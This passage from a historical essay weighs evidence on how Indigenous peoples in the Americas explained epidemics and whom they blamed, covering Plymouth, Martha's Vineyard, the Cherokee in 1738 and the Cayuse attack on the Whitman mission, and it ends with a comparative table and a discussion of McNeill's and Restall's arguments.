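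The same essay argues that the epidemic undermined Indigenous religion because thousands had died in the care of powwows, who were respected mainly as healers. It offers little evidence from these years, and its reports of people punishing and killing powwows for failed cures come from later in the century. The powwows who cursed Plymouth had lived through the epidemic and were still at work. People could also have explained a failed cure without blaming the powwow. Reed College's *Glossary* to a history of the Vineyard's converts notes that, according to some, the creator Cautantowwit caused incurable illness when he was angry.

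### The French captive's prophecy

The best-known story about the epidemic's meaning concerns a French sailor, one of a few shipwreck survivors whom Indians of the Massachusetts coast enslaved in the 1610s. In the version that American Heritage quotes, he told his captors that God was angry at their wickedness, would destroy them, and would give their country to people who wore clothes and did not live like beasts. They laughed and said they were too many for his God to kill. He answered that God had ways they knew nothing about. The epidemic came within a year or so.

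The colonists said they had heard this from Indians, and perhaps they had. A captive with no other means of resistance might easily threaten his masters with God's punishment. Survivors who remembered the threat could have come to believe that mistreating him had caused the disaster. But every surviving version comes from an English writer, years after the prophecy had apparently come true. The story also suited the English because it presented the land as promised to them by God.

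The versions also disagree. In the one that Thomas Morton, a trader, published in 1637, the captive rebukes the Indians for killing his shipmates and threatens them with destruction, but does not promise the country to anyone. In *Phineas Pratt Narrative*, which Pratt gave the Massachusetts authorities in 1662, the captive reads from a book that a people like the French will come and drive the Indians away, and the Indian speaker adds that the English must be those people. Pratt was by then an old settler asking for money. The story may go back to something a captive said, but it is poor evidence that the people who fell ill in 1616 thought the Christian God was punishing them.

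### A plague under the storehouse

Better evidence of what the Wampanoag believed comes from a political quarrel in 1622. Squanto, the colonists' interpreter, was from the village where Plymouth now stood. He had escaped the epidemic because an English captain had kidnapped him and taken him to Europe. He told other Wampanoags that the English kept the plague buried under their storehouse and could send it wherever they liked, and that he could persuade them to release it. The English had actually buried gunpowder there. According to American Heritage, Squanto hoped to win Massasoit's followers for himself.

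Squanto tried to use fear of disease to gain authority, but he failed. Massasoit kept his followers and wanted Squanto dead, so Squanto had to live among the English for the rest of his life. When another Wampanoag asked the colonists whether they controlled the plague, they said no, but that their God could send it against his enemies or their own.

Massasoit then asked the governor, William Bradford, to release the plague against an enemy sachem, and promised eternal friendship in return. Wingina's people had asked for nearly the same favour. Massasoit evidently thought the English might command a disease, but as an ally he saw a use for it. A later account in Constitution Society's *The Story of Squanto* mentions the supposed plague in the cellar and the hope of help against the Narragansett, but credits the arrangement to the "special providence" of God.

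As at Roanoke, respect for the English fell when they looked weak. By 1622 the Plymouth colonists were short of food again, and one of them complained that the Indians were "glorying in our weakness". Massasoit seemed cold towards them. Other Indians, apparently led by the Massachusett to the north, began planning to destroy Wessagusset, an English settlement whose colonists had behaved badly, and then Plymouth. New sickness among the Massachusett late that year may have held them back.

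In March 1623 Massasoit fell gravely ill with constipation. Winslow found the house full of visitors and chanting powwows. He fed Massasoit some preserves on the point of a knife, washed out his mouth and put him on a light diet. Massasoit recovered, and Winslow then treated his sick followers. Massasoit did not become a Christian, even though an Englishman had succeeded after the powwows failed in front of a crowd. By Winslow's account, Massasoit repaid the colonists by revealing the plot against them.

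Smallpox spread from Massachusetts Bay to the Connecticut Valley in 1633, when thousands of Puritans were arriving from England. This time it also reached the Narragansett, and John Winthrop, the governor of Massachusetts, heard that seven hundred of them had died. Disease struck the English that year too, and the contents list of an early chronicle, reproduced by Linguistic DNA, records an infectious fever that killed many people at Plymouth. Neither this epidemic nor the one before it led to large-scale conversion on the mainland. But the colonists made no organised effort to convert anyone there until the 1640s, so the absence of converts is weak evidence of what people believed.

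### Hiacoomes and the powwows

The first sustained English mission in the region began on Martha's Vineyard, a Wampanoag island south of Cape Cod. Thomas Mayhew and his son Thomas started a settlement there in 1642, and the son began preaching the following year. His first convert was Hiacoomes, who learned to read and write, taught his neighbours, and became a minister of the island's Indian church in about 1670, according to the American Antiquarian Society's *Hiacoomes*.

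Most of what historians know about his conversion comes from the younger Mayhew's letters, which supporters of the mission printed in London, and from *Indian Converts* (1727), a book by Mayhew's grandson Experience. The letters helped raise money, and both men looked for God's hand in events.

Hiacoomes was a man of low standing, and other Wampanoags on Martha's Vineyard made fun of him for visiting the English. In 1643 a strange illness made people run about as if delirious, with blackened faces and carrying weapons, though they hurt nobody. The islanders generally blamed this and other troubles on those who had abandoned the old ways. The sachem Pakeponesso asked Hiacoomes who would help him if his wife and two children fell ill, now that he had given up the powwows.

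In 1645 a sickness spread throughout Martha's Vineyard. Mayhew wrote that people who had at least listened to Christian advice suffered less, and that Hiacoomes and his family hardly suffered at all. The following year Myoxeo, a leading man in a village about six miles away, sent for Hiacoomes to explain what he knew. The sachem Towanquatick also came to listen. Myoxeo counted thirty-seven gods of his own and asked whether he should throw them all away for one. Hiacoomes replied that he had thrown away all of those and more, and that they could see he was still alive.

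People on the island could now make the comparison on which McNeill's argument depends, but between Wampanoag households and with no soldiers involved. It was weak evidence that God was protecting anyone, because one small family can escape an epidemic by luck. Hiacoomes's family may also have had fewer chances of infection because their neighbours mocked and avoided them, while people in the region crowded into the houses of the sick.

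The powwows faced a more direct test at a public meeting a few years later. People were describing how powwows had injured or killed their enemies, and asked whether anyone did not fear them. Hiacoomes said he did not fear them. When a powwow warned that his colleagues could kill every Christian on the island, Hiacoomes offered to stand among all the powwows while they did their worst, and said he put them under his heel. He lived, and others began to say they were not afraid either. While everyone feared the powwows, nobody could tell how many neighbours had doubts, so Hiacoomes's open defiance may have influenced people more than any sermon.

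Mayhew also treated the sick. After the powwows had given up on a man of about sixty with consumption, Mayhew prayed for him and he recovered. In 1647 Towanquatick's eldest son had a fever, and the powwows said that he would die because he had not come to them. Mayhew prayed, then opened a vein in the young man's arm with a penknife. The young man fainted but later recovered. Bleeding cannot have helped him much, and patients who died after Mayhew's prayers were less likely to be mentioned in a letter to London. Still, Towanquatick had seen the powwows' prediction fail and his son recover under an English healer.

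In 1652 Mayhew counted 283 people, besides young children, who had given up their old gods. Eight of them were powwows, or ritual specialists. If his figures are right, their conversion is strong evidence that the office was losing legitimacy. But the converts were still a small minority. Historians usually put the island's Wampanoag population in 1642 at about 3,000. David Silverman's *The Wampanoags* gives about 1,500 for 1670 and 900 for 1703. These estimates imply that the population fell by half within thirty years, though nobody recorded how many died in 1643 or 1645.

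Towanquatick gave Mayhew a different reason for wanting instruction. He said that wise men had taught the people long ago, but they had died and their wisdom was buried with them, and now people grew old without learning anything. Mayhew translated the speech and may have polished it. In his version, Towanquatick mourns teachers he respected and wants someone to do their work, but he does not say that their gods had failed him.

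### Churches that kept the land

By 1674, all but one of the roughly three hundred Indian families on Martha's Vineyard called themselves Christian, and ten Indian preachers served them, according to Silverman's *The Church in New England Indian Community Life*. The English could not have forced them to convert, since Wampanoags still outnumbered colonists on the island by up to fifteen to one in the 1670s. The elder Mayhew, who took over the mission after his son died in 1657, ruled mainly by persuasion. "The temporall sword is good," he wrote, but the spiritual one was "longer & more sharpe".

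The leading families remained in power after conversion, taking new posts as magistrates and church officials, although the powwows lost their place. At least six of the nine Indian magistrates whom Experience Mayhew described, and at least sixteen of thirty church officials, came from a sachem's family or had served as a sachem's counsellor. In 1675 nine of the ten counsellors of Mittark, the sachem of Aquinnah at the island's western end, also held church positions.

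Mittark kept missionaries out of Aquinnah until the early 1660s. Then Wamsutta, Massasoit's son and successor, began selling land there as though it were his own. Mittark then suddenly became a Christian. His people banished him for about three years, but he persuaded them to accept the mission and came home. Silverman points out that buyers needed the elder Mayhew's approval, so by converting, Mittark gained the one protector who could block the sales. After that, neither Wamsutta nor his successor Philip issued another deed for Aquinnah.

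Ordinary people could also use the church against their own sachem. When Keteanummin of Takemmy sold a large area to four colonists in 1669, his followers protested until he guaranteed them a square mile for as long as they kept to God's ways. Thirty years later he tried to take it back, and a group led by an Indian minister defeated him in court. His successor gave up his claims in 1702, and the congregation governed the village. The sachem's family had lost its legitimacy there because of land sales, not disease. As in the towns of central Mexico, the church helped the survivors keep their land.

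Kirsch (2021), in *Indigenous Land Ownership in 17th Century Mission Communities*, finds the same strategy across southern New England. She estimates that about 4,000 of the region's 10,000 to 11,000 Indigenous people lived in mission communities by 1674, and argues that legal title to land was an especially strong reason to join one. She acknowledges that none of the founders left a document explaining their decision, so her argument is an inference from what they did and what they gained.

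Concerns about land explain the conversions of the 1660s much better than those of the 1640s. When Hiacoomes and Towanquatick turned to Mayhew, few English lived on the island and the dispute over Aquinnah was still years away. The sickness of 1645 is more likely to have influenced these first converts, though Mayhew had a strong motive to exaggerate its influence. The families who joined twenty years later had already seen the effects of land deeds.

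### Why many mainland sachems held back

Heavy mortality was not enough to make people change gods. The epidemic of 1616–1619 had emptied whole villages among the mainland Wampanoag, yet they were not the first to convert, and Massasoit never did. According to the minister William Hubbard, he even tried during negotiations over a land sale to make the English promise not to draw his people away from their religion. He already had an alliance with Plymouth that did not weaken his authority at home, so a missionary could offer him little that he needed.

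Mainland sachems also had more to lose from the missions. John Eliot, who began preaching near Boston in 1646, reported that the Massachusett sachem Cutshamekin opposed a separate Christian town because its people would stop paying him tribute. A leader such as Massasoit drew tribute from many communities, and each one that joined a mission gained English patrons who might help it refuse to pay. The island sachems, by contrast, paid tribute to such leaders. Silverman thinks that Mittark's resistance to the mission made sense only while Wamsutta protected him.

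Some mainland leaders took up Christianity slowly. *Native Americans, Conversion, and Christian Practice in Colonial New England, 1640–1730* (Fisher 2009) describes Wannalancet, a sachem north of Boston whose town had suffered repeated Mohawk raids. By 1674 he had been attending sermons for four years and kept the Sabbath, but the English complained that he "hath stood off" from full commitment. That May he told Eliot that he would pray to the Christian God. Eliot's companion, Daniel Gookin, later heard that several of Wannalancet's people had left him because of it.

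## Healers held responsible: the Cherokee in 1738 and the Cayuse in 1847

A healer whose patients kept dying could lose his followers, as the powwows of Martha's Vineyard did, or his life, as happened to some healers in northwestern Mexico. The Cherokee of the southern Appalachians had only their own ritual specialists to turn to when smallpox struck in 1738. The Cayuse of the Columbia Plateau, in what is now Oregon and Washington, also had an American doctor when measles reached them in 1847, and they killed him.

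### Adair and the broken medicine pots

The Cherokee story comes from James Adair, a deerskin trader who published a history of the southeastern nations in London in 1775. The University of Utah reprints part of his account as Adair's *Varieties of Shame*. He wrote that slave ships brought smallpox to Charles Town, the main port of South Carolina, and that infected goods carried it to the Cherokee. It reduced their population by almost half in about a year.

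The ritual specialists said the sickness was divine punishment for young married people who, over the past year, had committed adultery in the thickets and trampled their neighbours' bean plots. They made the supposed offenders lie outdoors day and night with their chests bare to the dew, poured cold water on them, sang, and shook a gourd full of pebbles. When the disease kept spreading, the specialists met again and decided to sweat the patients and plunge them into the river, which was cold even in summer. According to Adair, the patients died at once. All the specialists then broke their consecrated medicine pots and threw away the other sacred things they used for healing.

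Adair wrote that the specialists broke their pots because they thought the objects "had lost their divine power by being polluted". They could think this and still believe in the power of unpolluted objects, so breaking the pots was not necessarily the public admission of failed powers that would support McNeill's argument. NCpedia, an online encyclopedia of North Carolina, nevertheless says that the epidemic almost destroyed people's belief in the medicine man's power.

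In the story, the specialists themselves destroy the objects, and nobody turns against the specialists or concludes that the English god is stronger. The Cherokee blamed the epidemic on their own people's sins, as McNeill would have expected, but those sins were breaches of Cherokee marriage law, and the remedy was to obey that law.

### What Adair could have known

The historian Paul Kelton has done the most to discredit how later writers used this story. They made a single episode represent the failure of Native healers in general, as Kracht (2015) explains in a review of Kelton's *Cherokee Medicine, Colonial Germs*.

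Adair's career gives another reason for caution. He entered the trade in 1735 among the Catawba, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *James Adair*, then moved to the Cherokee and soon after to the Chickasaw. The local history column *Archived Mountain Voices* dates the writing of his book to the 1760s, more than twenty years after the epidemic. He may have seen part of the epidemic, since he says he remembered a warrior in one Cherokee town who killed himself because smallpox had disfigured him. But he names no witness to the breaking of the pots. He also says that all the specialists did it, which one trader could not have seen for himself, because the Cherokee towns lay scattered across the mountains of what are now four states.

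He also disliked the people he was describing. He accused them of "priest-craft" and suspected that they had blamed the young couples out of spite, because their own bean plots lay next to the house where people danced at night. He respected some Cherokee medicine, and would have chosen an old Indian over any surgeon to treat a bullet wound, but he despised the healing rituals, which are the subject of this story.

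Adair also wanted to prove that American Indians descended from the ancient Israelites, and he saw Hebrew purity laws in much of what they did. The remark about pollution may therefore be his own interpretation. If it is, we no longer know what the specialists thought was wrong with the pots, and either explanation is harder to support.

Kelton suggests that Adair misunderstood the plunge into the river. The healers may have been performing a version of Going to Water, a rite that cleansed the patient and appeased the spirits. This would help explain the treatment, though a cold river would have been no less dangerous for someone with a high fever.

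### Cherokee medicine after the epidemic

In *Avoiding the Smallpox Spirits* (2004), Kelton argues that spiritual leaders in the Southeast slowed the spread of disease and thereby strengthened their own position, which is nearly the opposite of the usual reading of Adair. These leaders gave smallpox a place in their cosmology and advised people how to avoid it. The Cherokee came to see Charles Town as a source of infection and stayed away. They also held a seven-day smallpox ceremony, during which participants shut themselves off from outsiders. The University of Kansas' *Book details misconceptions about smallpox's role in Native depopulation* (2015) describes these medicine dances as a working quarantine. *Native Americans and The Smallpox Epidemic*, which summarises both sides of the debate, adds that people burned infected sites.

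The ceremony could have kept an infected visitor out for a week. But a dancer who had caught smallpox the day before it began would still have seemed healthy when it ended. The ceremony would have worked much better if people had repeated it or avoided outsiders for longer.

Adair wrote that the specialists kept the sick outdoors partly because they feared that a patient would pollute the house and cause the death of everyone in it. He treated this as superstition and did not recognise it as close to isolation, but it may have spared some of the patients' relatives.

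The epidemic may also have killed fewer elders than the total death toll suggests. Kracht notes that some Cherokees over forty survived it, probably because they had caught smallpox in the epidemic of 1696–1700. If so, the Cherokee kept more of the people who knew the ceremonies than the Wendat did.

Another part of Adair's book is hard to reconcile with a collapse of priestly authority. A European named Priber, whom Adair took for a French agent, settled among the Cherokee in about 1736 and persuaded them to crown their old chief priest as emperor. When South Carolina sent an officer to arrest Priber, a Cherokee war leader refused to give him up. In the empire's fifth year, after the smallpox, Priber set out to bring other nations into it. Adair surely exaggerated the empire, and his dates are imprecise. Still, by his account, the Cherokee had a priest as their nominal head both before and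 after the priests supposedly declared themselves powerless.

The Cherokee also continued to resist. In the war of 1759–1761, they attacked settlements in Virginia and the Carolinas after Virginians killed more than thirty Cherokee warriors who were returning home from helping the British fight the French. Colonial troops burned Cherokee towns, and the militias brought smallpox, which spread among refugees who were already short of food and living in crowded villages.

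Kelton believes that armies did more than germs to weaken the Cherokee. McMillen (2015), in *McMillen on Kelton, 'Cherokee Medicine, Colonial Germs'*, would extend this claim to Indigenous people throughout the Americas. That goes too far for central Mexico in 1576, where millions died without a war. The claim is more convincing for the Cherokee, whose population grew between 1721 and 1824, although that growth cannot show whether Adair was right that the population had halved in 1738. Kelton also rejects a story that smallpox struck down the Cherokee for opposing the Americans during the Revolution. He argues that the epidemic of those years largely missed them, and that the story was convenient because it hid a brutal war.

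In the early 1800s the Cherokee readily took up vaccination while keeping their own practitioners and rites. Toward the end of the century the anthropologist James Mooney collected about six hundred healing and other formulas on the Cherokee reservation in North Carolina, as he explains in *Sacred Formulas of the Cherokees*. Access Genealogy's *Cherokee Indian Hygiene and Medicine* reports that people also still used the sweat bath and cold water in a later smallpox outbreak, which killed about three hundred of the band. So Kelton is right that the healers kept their standing, though not all their treatments necessarily helped.

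That leaves only this much of Adair's story: smallpox killed many Cherokees in 1738 and 1739, the treatments failed in at least some towns, and some specialists there may have thrown away tools they considered spoiled. The story is not evidence that the Cherokee stopped trusting healers, and nothing in it suggests that anyone accused a healer of murder.

### Measles at the Whitman mission

Marcus and Narcissa Whitman, Protestant missionaries from New York State, set up a mission at Waiilatpu, near modern Walla Walla, in 1836. Marcus was a doctor. By 1847 they had converted hardly any Cayuse and were spending more and more of their time on American settlers, who passed through every year on the Oregon Trail. In 1843 Marcus had helped lead a wagon train of up to a thousand people.

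Boyd's *Pacific Northwest Measles Epidemic of 1847-1848* (1994) challenged the claim, made in many accounts including the National Park Service's *The Gathering Storm*, that the wagon train of 1847 brought the measles. His later book, quoted at length in Anderson's *Measles in the Columbia district, summer to fall 1847*, traces the disease to a party of Walla Walla who had ridden to California to trade for cattle. On 23 July a boy arrived ahead of the returning party. The artist Paul Kane, who was there, recorded that the boy took nearly three hours to name more than thirty dead because the women wailed after every name. Riders then carried the news, and probably the measles, to neighbouring peoples. The wagons arrived later and brought dysentery.

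Estimates of the Cayuse deaths range from about 40 percent of the tribe to about half. *Missionaries, measles, and manuscripts* (Norton and Booss, 2019) gives the lower figure. The National Park Service handbook gives the higher one, which covers deaths within two months and includes those from dysentery. A survivor of the attack, who was ten at the time, testified that five or six people died each day, though she was probably remembering the worst days.

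The Cayuse could see that far fewer people died at the mission. The same inequality appeared at Fort Vancouver, a trading post farther down the Columbia. According to Anderson's *Waiilatpu Massacre*, the post's journal recorded on 8 December that measles had laid up almost all the working hands and that "it is only the white who are able to work".

The deaths among the Cayuse were selective, as in McNeill's argument, and a resident missionary could explain them, but the Cayuse did not ask for baptism. They reasoned that measles was a white man's disease, so a white doctor must know the cure, and if their people were dying he must be withholding it. Many went back to their own treatment, a sweat bath followed by a plunge into the cold river. The National Park Service says this practically assured death, which sounds exaggerated, but it cannot have helped. The Cherokee had tried much the same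 treatment in 1738.

### When a failed cure looked like murder

The Cayuse called a healer a tewat. According to the handbook, if a tewat's patient died, custom allowed the relatives to take revenge by killing him, but Norton and Booss say that they rarely did so. The reason, according to Oregon Encyclopedia's *Whitman Massacre*, is that the peoples of the Plateau usually did not kill a healer just for failing. But they believed that great spiritual power could give its owner murderous intentions, so when a powerful healer's patient died, people might suspect that he had wanted the death.

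The Whitmans knew that a healer could be killed when a patient died. In May 1837, less than a year after they arrived, Narcissa wrote home that someone had killed a tewat, or healer, after an old war chief died in his care. In 1840 or 1841 John McLoughlin, who ran Fort Vancouver, warned Whitman to stop giving medicine to the Cayuse. He advised him to go away for two years, predicting that the Cayuse would then miss him and invite him back.

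People could judge a healer weak or hostile. If they thought his power had run out or his tools had gone bad, his patients could go to someone else, or he could get new tools. If they thought him hostile, they believed he still had his power and was using it against them, so going to another healer would not protect anyone while he was nearby. Killing a healer is therefore poor evidence that people had stopped believing in his power.

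A patient's death did not show whether the healer had tried to cure or to harm, so people considered who else was dying and what the healer might gain. The Cherokee specialists seem to have died along with everyone else and gained nothing from the epidemic. Whitman's household mostly survived, as the Jesuits had among the Wendat, and he had an obvious motive.

The Cayuse had worried about that motive before the measles came. In November 1845 Whitman told a colleague that Young Chief, a Cayuse leader, suspected the Americans of planning to take his people's country and property, and had complained of the new diseases they brought. A historian quoted by Norton and Booss wrote that Young Chief feared whites would use "poison and infection" to get the Indians' lands and horses. Some Indians had been poisoned by accident in an earlier incident.

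In the autumn of 1847, a newcomer named Joe Lewis made these fears more specific. Tiloukaikt, a Cayuse chief, later swore that Lewis had told him and others that Whitman was poisoning them. Lewis claimed to have heard the doctor say that he would kill all the Cayuse by spring and then take their horses and lands. The Oregon Secretary of State's *Defendants Request, Whitman Massacre Trial 1851* reproduces the oath, in which Tiloukaikt also swore that the wives and children of some of the accused had died after taking Whitman's medicine.

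Tiloukaikt was on trial for his life, so he had a strong motive to say this. But a prosecution witness, Josiah Osborne, supported part of his account. Osborne testified that Whitman, on the morning of his death, told him that the Cayuse called Whitman a sorcerer and accused him of giving them different medicines from those he gave to whites. Osborne's testimony is in Washington State University Libraries' *Trial Documents for the Five Men Convicted*.

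Offbeat Oregon, a popular history column, says that the Cayuse tested Whitman by sending him three patients, one of whom did not have measles, and that all three died. None of the witnesses in the trial record mentions a test, so it is probably best to leave it out of the explanation.

The Cayuse disagreed about Whitman. Oregon Encyclopedia's *Marcus Whitman* says that some saw him as a failed healer and others as a murderer who gave out poison. A chief named Stickus warned him the day before the attack that he was in danger.

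On 29 November 1847 several men came to the mission with hidden weapons, pretending to seek medical help. They killed both Whitmans and eleven or twelve other people. The Oregon Encyclopedia reports that sixty Cayuses and Umatillas took part in the attack, though only a few people had planned it. It counts fifty-three captives, while University of Idaho's *Kate and Sue McBeth, Missionary Teachers to the Nez Perce* counts forty-seven. One survivor testified that the attackers killed two more people on 8 December.

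Some of the victims had treated nobody, so revenge on a healer cannot fully explain the killings. Fear of losing the land better explains why the attackers killed them too. But measles made that fear urgent, because people who believed Lewis thought they had only until spring.

### The war and the trial

Peter Skene Ogden of the Hudson's Bay Company, the British fur-trading firm, ransomed the captives and brought them to Fort Vancouver in January 1848. By then American volunteers were at war with the Cayuse. According to Anderson, the Cayuse generally won the first skirmishes. Although they had just lost roughly half their people, they kept the Americans from catching the killers for about two years.

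Accounts differ on how five Cayuse men came to be surrendered, which affects what we can conclude about the tribe's leaders. Oregon Encyclopedia's *Whitman Massacre Trial* says that Whitman's Cayuse neighbours surrendered five volunteers. In Oregon Encyclopedia's *Cayuse Indian War (1847-1855)*, an official, with the Hudson's Bay Company's help, persuaded friendly Cayuse to offer five men. If the men volunteered, Tiloukaikt and the others gave themselves up for their people, which would be remarkable evidence of loyalty after such an epidemic. If other Cayuse handed them over, the war had divided the tribe. Both accounts could be partly true.

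The trial opened in Oregon City on 21 May 1850. The Cayuse had tried to present the killings as an act of war and to have their own losses considered, but the Americans refused, according to the Federal Death Penalty Project's *Klokomas, Iaiachalakis, Kiamasumpkin, Tiloukaikt, and Tomahas* (2021). The defence lawyers argued that United States law had not applied at Waiilatpu in 1847. Judge Orville Pratt rejected this argument and denied Tiloukaikt a delay to call a Cayuse witness about the poisoning story.

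The lawyers then offered to prove that the Cayuse customarily killed "their bad medicine men", but Pratt would not hear that evidence either. A modern list of his rulings, printed with the Washington State University Libraries documents, describes the custom as killing "ineffective medicine men". This changes the claim, because "bad" could mean incompetent or malicious, and the Cayuse who called Whitman a sorcerer plainly meant malicious. Because Pratt excluded the testimony, nobody asked Stickus, who was in court as a defence witness, to explain the difference.

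The jury took seventy-five minutes to convict all five men. A marshal hanged them on 3 June 1850, and five years later the Cayuse had to move to the Umatilla Reservation.

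## What the cases share and where they differ

The outcomes varied widely across the cases. Cherokee healers kept their standing after a smallpox epidemic, while the Cayuse killed an American doctor during a measles epidemic. The table below gives short answers to the four questions from the first section. It divides the Algonquian coast into Roanoke, the mainland Wampanoag and Martha's Vineyard because events in the three turned out so differently.

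| Case | Whom or what people blamed | Could they see a spared group? | Who gained authority | Did resistance fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico, 1520–21 | Nahua accounts name nobody | Not in Tenochtitlan; yes farther east | New lords, some of whom Cortés appointed | Briefly, through illness; then a siege of almost three months |
| Central Mexico, 1576–81 | Changed habits, God's will, or no known cause | Partly; Spaniards fell ill last | Town elders, through the church | Already under Spanish rule; towns defended land and churches |
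| Andes, 1560s | Baptism and neglect of the huacas | Perhaps; no witness relies on it | Preachers of Taki Onqoy | No; it grew, without a battle |
| Northwestern New Spain, 1590s–1620s | Baptism and the priests | Yes, once priests arrived | Jesuits on the coast, prophets in the mountains | Mayo and Yaqui kept the peace; three mountain peoples revolted |
| Wendat, 1634–50 | Jesuits, as sorcerers | Yes | War chiefs, perhaps | No; about ten years of war with the Iroquois |
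| Roanoke, 1585–86 | The English or their God | Yes | The English, for less than a year | It fell, then returned |
| Mainland Wampanoag, 1616–23 | Mostly unrecorded | Yes; the Narragansett | Massasoit kept his position | He allied with Plymouth |
| Martha's Vineyard, 1643–52 | People who had left the old ways | Yes, between households | Hiacoomes and Mayhew; sachems kept theirs | There was no war |
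| Cherokee, 1738–39 | Young adulterers, by Adair's account | No | Nobody, as far as the sources show | No; they went to war in 1759 |
| Cayuse, 1847 | Marcus Whitman | Yes | Nobody, as far as the sources show | No; they fought the Americans |

No case in the table follows McNeill's full sequence, in which people see that foreigners are spared, conclude that a stronger god has judged them, and submit. Roanoke comes closest, but the awe there lasted less than a year. The blame column has the weakest evidence, because missionaries, traders and officials reported most of the opinions in it.

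### Dead leaders and their successors

Deaths among leaders are the easiest effect to document. Nahua annals name lords who died in 1520, Kaqchikel annals name two kings, and the Jesuits described how Taretande and Aenon died. Afterwards people usually still believed in the dead leader's office and looked for somebody to do the work: the Nahuas of Cholula asked for new lords, the Kaqchikel chose new kings, and a Wendat war chief spoke in a civil council.

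In *Virgin Soils Revisited*, Jones (2003) disputes some historians' claim that these epidemics killed mainly young adults. He argues that most infections kill many infants and few schoolchildren, then become steadily more dangerous with age. If he is right, a first outbreak would have been especially dangerous for elders. Elders who survived a first smallpox outbreak would have been among the safest people in the village during a second, as some older Cherokees probably were in 1738.

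A leader's work could also expose him to infection. Jones describes how measles spread in Fiji in 1875 through a series of conferences that passed news of a treaty with Britain from the royal family to regional and local leaders. The Wendat councils, with their shared pipes, may have spread disease in a similar way, though nobody counted how many headmen died.

The records probably make this effect look more common than a loss of legitimacy. An annalist could note a king's death in a few words, but people's doubts about a living king were seldom written down.

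### Who lost trust when protection failed

Many of the cases would fit the simple hypothesis that an epidemic discredits whoever had promised protection from it. This applies to a friar as much as to a powwow, so unlike McNeill's version, it does not require the Christian God to gain authority from the epidemic.

Several cases suggest that epidemics weakened people's trust in religious authority, whether native or Christian. Wingina doubted his priests when he fell ill, and some families on Martha's Vineyard left the powwows. At Huatulco, people who had accepted Christianity remembered that their old gods used to tell them how to cure the sick. During the smallpox epidemic of the 1590s, Andean villagers threw their crosses into the street.

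But at least as many cases fit this pattern badly. The Cherokee kept their healers, and the Wendat kept their diviners even after a shaman's lacrosse game had failed to cure the country. Survivors of the 1576 epidemic took over a church whose prayers had not saved their neighbours. In Sinaloa and Sonora, the Jesuits kept their missions while most of their converts died. The Cayuse killed Whitman because they thought he was powerful. The Nahua who described the smallpox of 1520 did not blame priests for it.

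The hypothesis assumes that people take a failed cure as a sign of weakness. They could also take it as a sign of hostility, as the Cayuse did, or blame something else for blocking it, such as a witch or somebody's sin. If they blamed a witch, they needed a healer more than before. People could also give up on one person but keep the office, as the Mexican towns did when their friars stopped coming.

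People also needed a better alternative. The Wampanoags of Martha's Vineyard had Mayhew, but the Cherokee had no comparable rival in 1738. A narrower version of the hypothesis is therefore more plausible: protectors lose trust when they fail in public, people see the failure as weakness, and someone else seems to be doing better.

This version fits the Vineyard and Wingina well, and the coastal missions of New Spain fairly well. But it is a hypothesis whose conditions were added after looking at the cases, so the same cases cannot confirm it. Taki Onqoy is still hard to fit, since no witness from the 1560s says that villagers left the church because it had failed to stop an epidemic.

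### What people made of those who were spared

When they saw that their own people were dying and the newcomers were not, different peoples drew opposite conclusions. Wingina prayed with the English, the Wendat accused the Jesuits of sorcery, and the Cayuse attacked the mission. The preachers of Taki Onqoy could dismiss the contrast, because they taught that Spaniards and Andeans had different makers.

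People's beliefs about what the spared group wanted seem to have mattered more than the contrast between the sick and the spared. Wingina's people and Massasoit both wanted an alliance with the English and hoped to turn English power on an enemy. The Cayuse believed that Whitman wanted their land and horses. But even Wingina broke with the English within a year, once he had seen more of them.

The contrast was also less reliable than McNeill assumed, because Europeans could die in great numbers too. In Iceland, where the population was too small for smallpox to persist between outbreaks, the disease killed about 18,000 of some 50,000 inhabitants in 1707. Jones cites an estimate that 80 percent of the colonists at Jamestown, in Virginia, died between 1607 and 1625 from malnutrition, disease and despair. Native people who met sick and hungry colonists had much less reason to think that a god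 was protecting the newcomers.

### Outsiders who settled disputes and supplied food

Outsiders gained authority most securely when they did something people needed, and this could happen without anyone deciding that the old gods were dead. Cortés settled successions, the Jesuits in New Spain stored and handed out grain, Mayhew could block land sales, and the French supplied guns to Wendat converts.

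Missionaries lost authority where people connected them with settlers or mine owners. That may be why the Tepehuan killed priests while the Yaqui fed theirs, and why the Cayuse came to see Whitman as a danger. On Martha's Vineyard and in the Mexican towns, by contrast, the church helped people keep their land, and local leaders took over the church.

Land and labour predict the outcomes better than the number of deaths does. Huamanga, the region of Taki Onqoy, lost only 20 percent of its population between 1532 and 1570, according to Steve Stern, whom Jones cites. That is among the smallest losses in these cases, yet the region produced one of the clearest rejections of the colonial church. The Mayo and Yaqui lost twice that share within a decade and did not revolt, while the mainland Wampanoag lost far more and mostly kept their old religion. But these are a handful of peoples for whom good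 sources survive, and a place that lost nearly everyone would have had few people left to start a movement or describe one.

### Objections to the picture of collapse

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall argues, according to Publishers Weekly, that Indigenous people responded to the Spaniards shrewdly and practically and pursued their own political aims. He rejects the image of Indigenous societies sinking into collapse and despair. He points out that the conquerors' Indigenous allies vastly outnumbered them, and describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war.

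He still thinks disease mattered. He proposes five factors to explain the outcome, and a summary by SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, lists epidemic disease first and disunion among Indigenous peoples second. He therefore objects to the idea that people gave up, but his view is compatible with direct losses and the deaths of office-holders having had an effect.

The evidence from 1520 and 1521 supports him, since both Tenochtitlan and Tlaxcala kept fighting after smallpox. But a practical decision can also be a sign that a ruler has lost legitimacy. The villagers of Takemmy took their sachem to court over land because they had concluded that he no longer protected them, not because they were in despair.

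A moral argument often accompanies the historical one. ICT, a Native American news organisation, reported in an article about Restall that scholars increasingly think tragic accounts of conquest deny people the sense that they control their own lives. This may be a good reason to choose carefully which stories to tell, but it is not evidence about what happened, since a people can be active and resourceful and still lose faith in a ruler.

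Restall's critics have also asked who still believes the myths. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a 2004 review in Times Higher Education, complained that earlier revisionists had dissected much of what Restall attacked and that he sometimes set up straw men. The complaint is fair for some of the cruder ideas the review mentions, such as the natural inferiority of Indians. It is weaker for disease, since EBSCO's reference article still repeats the idea of divine favour.

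Jones raises a different objection, about why so many people died. He argues that malnutrition, overwork, war and the loss of land made populations vulnerable, and his best evidence is how much the losses varied. Linda Newson calculated die-off ratios of 58 to 1 on the coast of Peru but only 3.4 to 1 in the highlands. Jones takes a ratio of 4 to 1 to mean that 75 percent died, so these figures imply losses of about 98 and 71 percent. In Mexico the ratios ranged from 47.8 to 1 down to 6.6 to 1, also depending on altitude.

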